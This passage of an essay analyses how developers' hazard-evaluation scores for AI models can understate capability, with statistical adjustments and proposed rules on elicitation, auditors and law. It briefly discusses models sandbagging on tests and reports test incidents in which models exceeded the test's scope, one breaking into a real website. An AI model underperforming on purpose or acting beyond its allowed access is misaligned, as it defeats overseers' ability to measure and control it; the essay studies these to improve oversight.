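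In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues explain mathematically how such a pattern could arise without any leaked questions. They model testing as a game in which an evaluator announces how it will score models, and a developer then decides what to train for. If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks that leaves out some useful abilities, the developer has no reason to work on the missing ones. If the evaluator instead picks a task at random and keeps it secret, the developer does best by training for everything it thinks might come up.

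Secrecy wears off as developers learn from past tests. Suppose there are *N* possible tasks and the evaluator reveals *k* of them in each of *t* rounds. Under the model's assumptions, the loss from specialised training is at most

$$4B\,\frac{kt}{kt+N}$$

where *B* is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on any one task. With 100 possible tasks and five revealed each week, the limit reaches half its maximum after 20 weeks. Revealing fewer tasks slows this down but makes each score noisier. Truong and colleagues' remedy is for evaluators to keep adding new kinds of task.

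The theory is relevant to the CAISI results because it predicts that a developer's published scores will be reproducible but will still overstate the model's overall ability. It doesn't show that DeepSeek trained this way.

CAISI found the same pattern on a smaller scale when it tested another Chinese model. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and said its coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reproduced the company's scores on GPQA and a mathematics test, but on PortBench the model scored about 42%, well below even the older Opus 4.6. CAISI used Z.ai's recommended prompt for its mathematics tests. Without it, the scores were 5–10% lower, so a tester who left it out could have reported a gap and blamed Z.ai.

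Z.ai advertised GLM-5.2's coding ability but published no results for its hacking ability, leaving outsiders to measure it. CAISI found the model about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and judged it probably the most capable at hacking among models with public weights at the time. Comparing advertised scores with retests can't show this difference in effort, because Z.ai gave no hacking score to compare.

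## How a reader should adjust a developer's hazard score

Most readers of a system card cannot rerun its tests, but they can adjust a hazard score rather than accept it as printed or dismiss it because the developer had an interest in the result. A sensible reader works out how the developer got the score, compares it with the scores of models with similar general ability, and allows for how far outsiders have exceeded comparable scores in the past.

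### Recovering the settings

The reader should start with the settings that can hold a score down, such as the token budget, the number of attempts and the version of the model. If the developer gives results at several budgets and the score was still rising at the largest, the final figure is only a lower bound. A curve that has levelled off is more reassuring, but McFadyen and colleagues warn that a timeout or a cap on the number of steps can also flatten it, so the reader needs to know what ended the runs.

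Some important settings are too obscure for most system cards to mention. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight sets of cybersecurity questions using ten models. The software for one set cut off every response at the first line break. Qwen3.6 reasons in writing before it answers, so it was cut off while still reasoning and its answers were blank. When the researchers let it finish, its score rose by 85.9 percentage points. Anyone who read the raw answers would have noticed the problem immediately, but a reader who saw only the score could not have detected it.

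Refusals can make a score almost meaningless. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gave models three biology tasks that involve writing code. On the most sensitive one, which tests whether a model can get past the safety screening of DNA orders, GPT-5.4 and two Claude models refused every time.

For those three models, the score would be 0% if refusals counted as failures and 100% if they counted as successes, and a reader can't use a statistical correction to choose between the two. The reader needs results from versions of the models that don't refuse.

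*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes flagging any case where different parties' scores for the same model differ by more than 5% of the scale. A flag is a useful prompt to compare the parties' test settings, but on a small test, chance alone will often trigger it. If two testers each give a model 100 fresh questions of a kind it answers correctly 30% of the time, their scores will differ by more than five points in about 40% of such comparisons.

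### What the model's general scores predict

Models that do well on one test usually do well on others, so a model's general scores can help predict its hazard score. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and fits a curve for each benchmark that gives the expected score at any value of the index. A reader can do the same for a hazard test by fitting

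$$\ln\frac{h}{1-h} = a + bG$$

to earlier models, where *h* is the hazard score and *G* is the general index. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fit gives *a* = −15.2 and *b* = 0.1, and that a new model has an index of 150. Its predicted log-odds are −0.2, or a score of 45%. If the developer reports 30%, the model is 15 points below the line.

Whether a 15-point shortfall is large depends on how accurate such predictions usually are. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) used earlier models to predict later models' scores on six general benchmarks. The typical error was about 7 points when the predictions used the model's other benchmark results, and about 15 when they used only its release date. If hazard tests are as predictable as those benchmarks, a 15-point shortfall is about twice the 7-point error and worth asking the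 developer about.

The best direct evidence on hazard tests comes from *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which compared the general ability of 26 chat models with their scores on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons or attack computers. For comparison, the table also shows how closely general benchmarks track each other, using figures from *Safetywashing*, Epoch AI and *One Capability or Many?* (2026), which covers 421 models.

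| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| General ability and WMDP biology | 0.88 |
| General ability and WMDP cybersecurity | 0.86 |
| General ability and WMDP chemistry | 0.81 |
| General benchmarks with each other (Ren and colleagues) | 0.68 on average |
| General benchmarks with each other (Epoch AI) | 0.73 (median) |
| General benchmarks with each other (*One Capability or Many?*) | 0.79 on average |

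(Ren and colleagues print the WMDP figures with a minus sign, because they count less hazardous knowledge as a better score.)

So in 2024, hazardous knowledge tracked general ability at least as closely as ordinary benchmarks tracked each other. This makes the comparison worth doing, but a correlation of 0.88 is less precise than it sounds. If we treat it as an ordinary linear correlation, the typical prediction error is still

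$$\sqrt{1-0.875^2} \approx 0.48$$

or about half of the overall spread in hazard scores.

The models in that study also ranged from a tiny one with half a billion parameters to some of the best open models of the time. Epoch AI points out that a wide range pushes correlations up, since almost any test will rank a very old model below a very new one. If the spread of general ability shrinks to a fraction *u* of what it was, a correlation *r* becomes

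$$r' = \frac{ur}{\sqrt{1-r^2+u^2r^2}}$$

The hazard score matters most for leading models. If general ability varies only a third as much among them, the correlation of 0.875 would fall to about 0.52.

Small samples can also mislead. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports that one measure from an agent-safety benchmark had a correlation of 0.85 with general knowledge across the first nine models tested, but only 0.16 across 20 models. A reader who fits a line to the last eight or nine system cards could easily see a pattern that isn't there.

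WMDP is also the kind of hazard test most likely to resemble a general benchmark, because both use multiple-choice questions about facts. There is some evidence that general scores also predict performance on longer tasks. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) used much weaker models to predict accurately how well GPT-4 and Claude 2 would work as agents. But differences in scoring rules can change how models rank, even on similar tasks. Berriche and colleagues found that a single factor explained 95% of the variation in scores across 23 cybersecurity tasks. Yet in two pairs of very similar tasks, the same models ranked quite differently on each task, largely because one task in each pair gave partial credit or accepted alternative names and the other didn't.

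### Reasons for a result below the line

A model can be below the line because its developer prioritized other abilities. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that, after general ability, the next pattern in benchmark data mostly separated Anthropic's models from the rest. Those models were better at agentic tasks and worse at vision and mathematics than their overall scores implied. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) shows the same strength in software in recent models, though the gap in mathematics may be closing. Nobody thinks Anthropic was hiding its models' mathematical ability. A developer may also have trained a model to forget dangerous biology. The low score is then intended, and the useful question is whether an attacker could restore the knowledge.

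The model itself may cause a low hazard score by sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. Redwood Research suggests that a sudden departure from the trend could reveal this, but adds that many abilities develop too irregularly for such a departure to be strong evidence.

A result on the line doesn't rule out under-elicitation either. If every developer's hazard scores are too low by the same amount, the line will be too low as well, and no result will stand out. The reader should fit the line to outsiders' scores where possible. In biology, SecureBio publishes a dashboard of results for models from nine companies, all run with identical settings, and combines them into an index built like Epoch AI's. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI's index is the nearest equivalent, but many of its scores come from developers.

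Even outsiders may put less effort into finding good methods for hazard tests than for popular benchmarks. Pimpale and colleagues made two sets of forecasts for January 2026, one based on a plain scaffold and one that included the best public results. The forecasts were 54% and 87% on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and 55% and 66% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. The researchers thought the gap was smaller on Cybench because people had put far less effort into finding good methods for it. Their explanation is believable because scaffolds and larger token budgets have produced large gains on other hacking tests, though better scaffolds may also just help less with hacking.

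*Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that Epoch AI's general index uses each model's best score on a benchmark across all the settings tried. A hazard score from a single low-effort setting can fall below the fitted line for that reason alone. The line has to be fitted to hazard scores obtained with about as much effort as the new one.

### Adding an allowance for past retests

Comparing a score with the line can raise doubts about the score, but it doesn't correct it. To estimate a corrected score, the reader can use the retest gaps found for earlier models. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) similarly suggests that testers who can't reach a model's full ability use past improvements in elicitation to estimate how much is missing.

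Medical statisticians have made this kind of adjustment to drug trial results. *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta‐analysis* describes using 866 earlier trials to predict the bias in a new trial from its particular flaws, such as patients knowing which treatment they received. The method estimates both the average bias and a range of likely biases, and a reader adjusting a hazard score needs both.

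Here is an example with invented numbers. A developer reports 30% on a biology test, and the company's policy calls for stronger safeguards above 50%. Outsiders who retested comparable models on comparable tests scored 0.6 higher in log-odds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The log-odds of 30% are −0.85, so the adjusted estimate is

$$-0.85 + 0.6 = -0.25 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{1}{1+e^{0.25}} \approx 44\%$$

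If the gaps follow a bell curve, 90% of retests would have log-odds below −0.25 + 1.28 × 0.5 = 0.39, which is a score of about 60%. The chance that a retest would exceed the 50% threshold is about 31%, because that threshold has log-odds of zero, half a standard deviation above the estimate.

The conclusion changes completely if past retests showed no gap on average:

| | Average gap 0.6 | Average gap 0 |
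|---|---|---|
| Adjusted estimate | 44% | 30% |
| 90th percentile | 60% | 45% |
| Chance of exceeding 50% | 31% | 5% |

By the same arithmetic, a reader who wants to be 90% sure that a retest would stay below 50% needs a reported score under about 22% if the average gap is 0.6, or under about 35% if the gap is zero. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) similarly recommends that developers set a cautious threshold in advance to make up for imperfect elicitation.

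The 44% is an estimate of what a typical outside tester would get. It isn't the most the model can do, because outsiders miss things too. The reader also shouldn't add the 0.6 to the model's shortfall from the line, because weak testing could cause both and would then be counted twice.

### Where the correction goes wrong

The biggest problem is that nobody has published enough retests to support 0.6 or any other figure. *The novelty exposed* (2026) found that only eight of 40 technical reports on open-weight models included any third-party evaluation. Most outside tests of hazards also use different tasks from the developer's, so they can't be used to measure the gap between the developer's score and an outside one.

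Suppose the average of 0.6 came from only five retests. The 95% interval for the true average would then run from about zero to 1.2. The chance of exceeding the threshold is 5% at the bottom of that range and 76% at the top. Averaging over this uncertainty gives 34%, close to the original 31%, but the agreement is misleading because the next few retests could change the estimate a lot.

Even in medicine, where the data are much better, correcting for bias makes estimates less precise. *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2009) adjusted eight studies of a treatment in pregnancy, using experts' opinions about the likely biases. The combined estimate moved by about 10%, while its variance almost tripled, which makes the margin of error about 1.7 times as wide. An honest adjustment to a developer's hazard score will probably also increase the reader's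 uncertainty more than it changes the score.

**Outsiders may publish mainly the retests with surprising results.** If true gaps average zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, and outsiders publish only when their score exceeds the developer's by more than 0.3, the published gaps will average 0.61. Selection alone could therefore produce the whole allowance in the example. The reader should check whether the collection includes retests that found little or no gap. If it has none, the reader should seriously consider that the average gap may be zero.

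Adding the same allowance to every developer's score penalizes careful developers. If a company tested thoroughly and reported 44%, its adjusted score would be 59%, above the threshold. A careless rival that reported 30% for an equally able model would stay below the threshold even after the adjustment. If readers did this routinely, developers would have another reason not to test thoroughly.

The remedy is to let each developer's record count. Suppose that developers' average gaps vary around 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and that the gaps for any one developer vary around its own average with a standard deviation of 0.4. (Together these give the 0.5 in the example.) If four retests of one developer's models found an average gap of only 0.1, the developer's own record gets a weight of

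$$\frac{0.3^2}{0.3^2 + 0.4^2/4} \approx 0.69$$

and its allowance falls from 0.6 to about 0.25. The adjusted estimate becomes 36%, and the chance of exceeding the threshold drops from 31% to 9%. A developer with no retests can earn a smaller allowance by describing its elicitation in detail, provided that past developers who did so had smaller gaps.

**A fixed adjustment is unreliable for scores near 0% or 100%.** If a model fails all 20 tasks, adding half a success and half a failure, then adding the allowance of 0.6 to the log-odds, gives about 4%. But the model may have failed only because it couldn't use its tools, and fixing that could raise its score to 40%. A fixed shift in log-odds can't account for such a jump, so the reader has to find out why the score was zero.

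When scores are near the maximum, a test may barely register further gains in capability. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many biology tasks no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains were mostly on the difficult tasks. Results on the difficult tasks are therefore more useful than the overall score.

The real maximum may also be well below 100%. ExploitGym asks models to turn known software flaws into attacks that run the attacker's code, but its creators estimate that only 60–70% of the flaws allow this. Epoch AI therefore treats 65% as the maximum. A model that scores 60% has achieved 92% of that maximum, and a reader should make this conversion before calculating log-odds.

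Readers may need to adjust a hazard score down, rather than up, when the dangerous capability is also a selling point. A developer that markets its model's hacking skill has a reason to push hacking tests hard, and Irregular's results for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max showed less improvement than OpenAI's own. If retests of hacking scores had averaged 0.3 lower in log-odds, a reader would expect a reported score of 30% to come out at about 24% on a retest.

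If the developer's successes were genuine, the model has already shown that it can reach 30%, and the outsider's 24% only means that the outsider failed to repeat the result. The reader should lower the estimate of the model's ability only if some successes came from cheating or looked-up answers, or depended on help that a real attacker wouldn't have. For hacking, a sensible starting point is an allowance of zero with a wide spread. There is little evidence to support applying an allowance from biology retests to hacking.

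The correction is most useful for checking how much the developer's conclusion depends on its elicitation. If a reported score stays well below the threshold even with an allowance of 1.2, the reader can mostly stop worrying about weak elicitation on that test, unless something like a tool failure explains the low score. If an allowance of 0.3 would change the verdict, the developer should give the public a much fuller account of how it tested.

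### Why a corrected score is not a measure of harm

Even if the adjustment is exactly right and the model can solve 44% of the tasks, that figure only measures its performance on those tasks. Barnett and Thiergart note that a model's score on some questions from a set predicts its score on others from the same set, but real attackers don't draw their problems from a test set.

The choice of test can matter more than the correction for under-elicitation. Epoch AI considers the Virology Capabilities Test much more informative about real biological risk than WMDP, because it covers practical laboratory knowledge, while WMDP covers hazardous textbook-style facts. A reader who raises a WMDP score from 70% to 80% still learns little about whether the model could help someone grow a virus.

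Test scores can also overstate or understate practical success. In the 2025 laboratory trial, AI gave beginners no detectable advantage in finishing the core tasks, despite the models' high scores on written tests. Liu and colleagues saw the opposite when an OpenAI model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot to join pieces of DNA. All three real experiments worked, a better success rate than in the simulated version of the task. The researchers think this was because the model didn't always check its work in the simulator, whereas in the laboratory a person gave it each error message until the program ran.

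Most serious harms also take several steps. If an attacker must complete five steps and the test covers one, raising the model's success on that step from 30% to 44% makes the whole attack at most about 1.5 times as likely to succeed, assuming the other steps are unaffected. If the attacker could already do that step without AI, or cannot complete another, the improvement makes no difference. This is why Liu and colleagues want benchmarks to cover the separate steps on a path to harm, though their three tasks cover only some of them.

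Any harm that a model might cause on its own initiative depends on its willingness as well as its ability. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured how often models chose dangerous actions and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between their general ratings and their safety. General scores can therefore help a reader estimate what a model is able to do, but are very little help in predicting whether it would choose to do it.

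## Rules and institutions that weaken the incentive

A rule could weaken the incentive by making weak testing easier to detect, giving the developer less control over testing, or reducing the burden that a high hazard score brings. Each approach has drawbacks, and most give developers a new way to avoid the burden.

### Publishing the test conditions

Outsiders can't object to a small token budget if the developer never mentions it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, written after consulting 23 experts. Three of its 28 criteria concern elicitation. Under these, developers should name the exact version of the model they tested, list the safeguards that were active, and describe how they tried to bring out the model's abilities. To get full marks for that description, a developer must include details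 such as the prompts, the tools and the limits on tokens or time. If a detail would help attackers, the developer can show it to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish that body's statement instead.

The standard also calls for results under different conditions. In its worked example, an imaginary model scores 47.3% with ordinary settings and 52.6% with a better scaffold. It scores 63.7% when the testers also raise the limits and keep the best of five answers. A reader who saw only the first figure would not know that a more determined tester could raise the score by about 16 percentage points.

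In October 2025, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti's *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* compared the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM standard, which all three researchers had helped to write. Of the 23 criteria they counted, 16 were each partly met by at least one report. No report met the other seven, which included full details of elicitation and a statement of which results would have changed the company's conclusion. The companies had published these reports before STREAM existed, so the omissions reflect habit rather than a rejection of the standard.

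A test's format can affect whether it reveals an improvement. OpenAI gave o3 a virology test in which the model had to pick one correct answer, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, which wrote the test, later used a harder format in which the model had to find every correct answer. In that format o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier format had hidden an improvement. SecureBio had not yet recommended the harder format when OpenAI published its report, so OpenAI's use of the easier one is weak evidence about its motives.

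STREAM's main weakness is that it measures how well a developer reports a test rather than how good the test is. A developer could earn full marks by describing a weak test in detail, though critics could then point out the missing steps without access to the model. Developers also have some good reasons for secrecy, since elicitation methods can be commercially valuable and dangerous.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that developers should publish the results of dangerous-capability tests both with and without safeguards. Results without safeguards show what an attacker could do after bypassing them, while results with safeguards show how well they work. Readers could then tell whether a model scores low because it lacks the ability or only because it refuses to answer.

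In *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), the same researchers illustrated the difference with four models. They had no versions without safeguards, so they measured chemistry knowledge with questions mild enough to avoid refusals, then rewrote the questions as dangerous requests. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70–75% on the mild questions. GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests, while o1 complied with fewer than 15%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but scored only 45% on the mild questions. Judged by refusals alone, o1 and Gemini would look similar, although o1 would be much more useful to an attacker who bypassed its safeguards.

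Companies can still disagree about what "without safeguards" means. Bowen and colleagues found that Meta had described some models as "without guardrails" even though they kept refusing requests. Removing refusals can also damage a model. McCaslin and colleagues note that on two of OpenAI's chemical and biological tests, o1 scored higher with its safeguards than without them. Publishing both results would at least reveal this problem, and a cautious reader would use the higher score.

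A developer can also commit in advance to test as hard as a likely attacker would. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies on how well their policies justified their elicitation methods, including whether those methods matched likely attackers. OpenAI received 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft received 75%, and five companies received zero. These scores only measure written promises. OpenAI had the same policy in force when it tested GPT-5, but it did not report any attempt to lengthen the model's short runs.

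### What outside testers need

An outside tester needs enough time and computation, a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and technical help of the kind METR lacked when it tested o1.

Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some testers now get days instead of weeks before a release. They often share a single connection to the model, with a cap on how much they can use it. Suppose a tester wants to run the AI Security Institute's 71 hacking tasks five times each with 50 million tokens per run. If every run used its full budget and the connection allowed an invented one million tokens a minute, the work would take

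$$\frac{71 \times 5 \times 50}{1} = 17{,}750 \text{ minutes} \approx 12 \text{ days}$$

A tester with five days would have to cut the token budget, the number of attempts or the number of tasks, and might then get a low score that seemed to confirm the developer's own.

Good tests are also becoming expensive to build. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder hacking benchmark would require buying information about unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Twenty would cost $1–2 million before any testing.

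Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said the testing windows were short and access was limited because companies let testers in voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he told Axios. Chan didn't describe any tester softening a finding, and METR has criticised Anthropic bluntly while depending on it for access. But a tester can also please a developer by accepting a narrow assignment or not asking for another week, and the public wouldn't hear about either. None of the twelve safety frameworks contained a promise not to interfere with outsiders' findings.

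Giving testers better access has become riskier as models improve. OpenAI (2026) described two incidents from July 2026. In one, the AI Security Institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards and gave them internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. It later identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. In the other, Irregular told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. The name of an imaginary target happened to match a real web address, and a model broke into that site.

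OpenAI said it would review how it handles requests for internet access and weaker safeguards. Stricter conditions are reasonable after such incidents, but they also give a developer a defensible reason to refuse the access that would produce a high score. Secure testing facilities outside developers' control would reduce this problem, but they would need funding.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

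The best experimental evidence about auditors' independence comes from audits of factory pollution. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measure emissions and report to the regulator. A factory could choose an auditor with a reputation for leniency. The average audit cost about 24,000 rupees, or $480, which was less than the estimated cost of doing the work properly. Some auditors apparently didn't take all the measurements.

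Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 factories over two years. They randomly placed about half of the factories in the new system, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
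- Independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings, chosen at random, on unannounced visits.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the repeat readings earned more.

The table shows how many readings of particles in factory smoke were just below the legal limit, meaning between 75% and 100% of it.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings | 73% | 39% |
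| Repeat readings by the colleges | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported only 7% of factories as over the limit for these particles, while the repeat readings showed that 59% were. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as legal. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest ones improved most.

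Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015 and now uses software to make the assignments.

The experiment tested all four changes together, so it can't show what would happen if factories only stopped choosing their auditors. Duflo and colleagues think the changes reinforce one another. For instance, a higher fee without repeat readings would leave an auditor free to take a bribe as well. They caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

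For AI, the study is good evidence that a tester's report can depend on who picks and pays the tester. An equivalent system might charge developers a fee, use the money to pay testers chosen by someone else, and have a second team repeat some of the tests. But there are important differences:

Gujarat's auditors could measure pollution with a standard procedure, but even an honest AI tester may miss what a model can do. Paying AI testers to agree with a second team could backfire, because the safest way to agree would be for both teams to use the same plain scaffold. A better scheme would reward testers who show that a model can do more than the first team found, after checking that the successes are genuine.

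In the study's first year, 42 audit firms took part. Far fewer groups can test whether a leading AI model can help with biological weapons, so a random draw would offer little choice and might pick a group without the right skills.

**The regulator already punished factories.** In the year before the study, about one factory in ten had its utilities cut off. More accurate reports probably changed the factories' behaviour because bad readings could lead to penalties. Independent AI testing would have less effect if a developer could release a model despite an alarming report.

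### Legal duties

The European Union has the most direct rule on elicitation. Its AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce serious risks, and they can show that they comply by signing the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art, minimise under-elicitation, and match the abilities of likely attackers. The European Commission reports that most relevant developers have signed.

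Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has also had the power to enforce the EU AI Act's duties on these developers. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can test models itself, and a regulation the Commission adopted in 2026 sets out how it selects independent experts to help. Its other powers include demanding documents, requiring a developer to reduce a risk, and imposing fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

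In the earlier invented example, thorough testing became more profitable for the developer only when the penalty reached about $213 million, assuming that outsiders exposed one in four missed crossings. The European maximum penalty of three per cent of annual turnover exceeds that figure for companies with turnover above about $7.1 billion. It could be large enough to change a developer's decision, but only if the AI Office can detect weak testing and prove that it broke the rules.

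The EU AI Office may have too few resources for that. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain, which judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising these models by 2030.

The Code also requires independent outside evaluators, with two exemptions. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, a developer can skip outside evaluation if it can't appoint a qualified evaluator, or if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. Similarity depends partly on comparable benchmark results. If the developer produces those results, weak testing could make a new model look similar to an older, safer one and help the developer avoid evaluators who might have found the difference.

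California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on companies' own promises. The safety framework it requires must also cover models a developer uses only internally, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* explains. Large developers face fines of up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. In the invented example, deterring under-elicitation would take a $53 million penalty even if exposure were certain, so a single $1 million fine would be far too small by itself.

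The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith. The ban could help against a company that hides a high score, but it does little about one that tests gently and reports the result honestly, unless that company also claims to have tested thoroughly. Enforcing a company's own promises gives it a reason to make vague ones, such as a promise to match a hypothetical attacker's effort rather than to use 1% of compute.

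New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. As in California, the main duties are to plan, publish and report, and the law doesn't give a state laboratory the right to test every new model.

Britain's AI Security Institute is an expert testing body, but it has depended on developers' cooperation. In November 2024, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, promised a law to make companies' voluntary testing agreements binding. Axios still described testing before release as voluntary in a July 2026 report on the testers' difficulties.

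With a legal right to test, the institute would no longer need an invitation. That wouldn't guarantee a good test, because a company can hand over a model on time and still be slow to explain its tools or fix a broken connection. A useful law would have to cover technical help, usage limits and access to versions of the model that don't refuse requests. It would also need to let testers publish their findings, except for dangerous details.

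### Making less depend on the score

Companies that adopt safeguards before a model is proven dangerous, as several did for biological risks in 2025, lose most of their reason to avoid a high score on dangerous-capability tests.

The drawback is that some models get safeguards they don't need. In the invented example, thorough testing has a 50% chance of finding a crossing, and the safeguards cost $50 million. A company that always installs them will spend an average of $25 million on safeguards that thorough testing would have shown to be unnecessary. The safeguards will also block harmless answers for some users.

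This approach can also move the incentive for weak testing from capabilities to safeguards. A company that must have safeguards will want evidence that they work, and it usually decides how hard to attack them. It could install a weak filter, try a few old jailbreaks and report that the filter stopped them all. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found no company with a measurable standard, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. Only OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 described any outside check of their safeguards against misuse, and both left it optional.

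Another option is to require safeguards, or at least more testing, once a model reaches a certain level of general ability. Developers want high general scores to advertise, so a company that lowered its score to avoid the rule would hurt its own marketing. EU law already uses a related trigger that doesn't depend on test scores, presuming that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations.

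General ability is an imperfect guide to danger, however. Among leading models, its correlation with hazardous knowledge may be only about 0.52. Suppose a rule requires safeguards for the half of those models with the highest general ability, and both abilities follow bell curves. The share of all leading models that are in the more dangerous half but escape the rule would be

$$\frac{1}{4} - \frac{\arcsin(0.52)}{2\pi} \approx 16\%$$

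Another 16% would need safeguards despite being in the less dangerous half. A small model built for biology could also stay below the line, while a developer that had removed dangerous knowledge from a large model would get no credit for doing so. A company could also neglect the official benchmark and advertise its scores on others. General ability therefore seems better suited to deciding which models need thorough hazard testing than to replacing that testing.

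Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI research by tying one threshold to the overall pace of progress. In the policy's example, better algorithms and more hardware together multiply effective computing power by nine in a year. Doubling that pace would fit two such years of progress into one, for a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. Weak testing on a single hazard evaluation would barely affect this measure, but in a close case the result can still depend on which baseline the company chooses.

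Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports on a regular schedule, so the main judgement about risk doesn't always come days before a launch. To cover the gaps between reports, Anthropic also promises a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already assessed.

Anthropic's rules require any outside reviewers of a Risk Report to have no financial stake in the company and not to depend entirely on it and similar companies for their income. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. Reviewers receive a nearly complete version of the report and can publish criticism, including of Anthropic's redactions, as long as they protect confidential information. These rules address part of Chan's worry, although Anthropic still proposes the reviewers.

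A high score still brings an extra burden, because crossing the threshold for automating research can make a review mandatory. Reviewers get 30 days to comment, and Anthropic can decide before they finish. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews completed before its board and the Trust consider the report, and that it may later require this.
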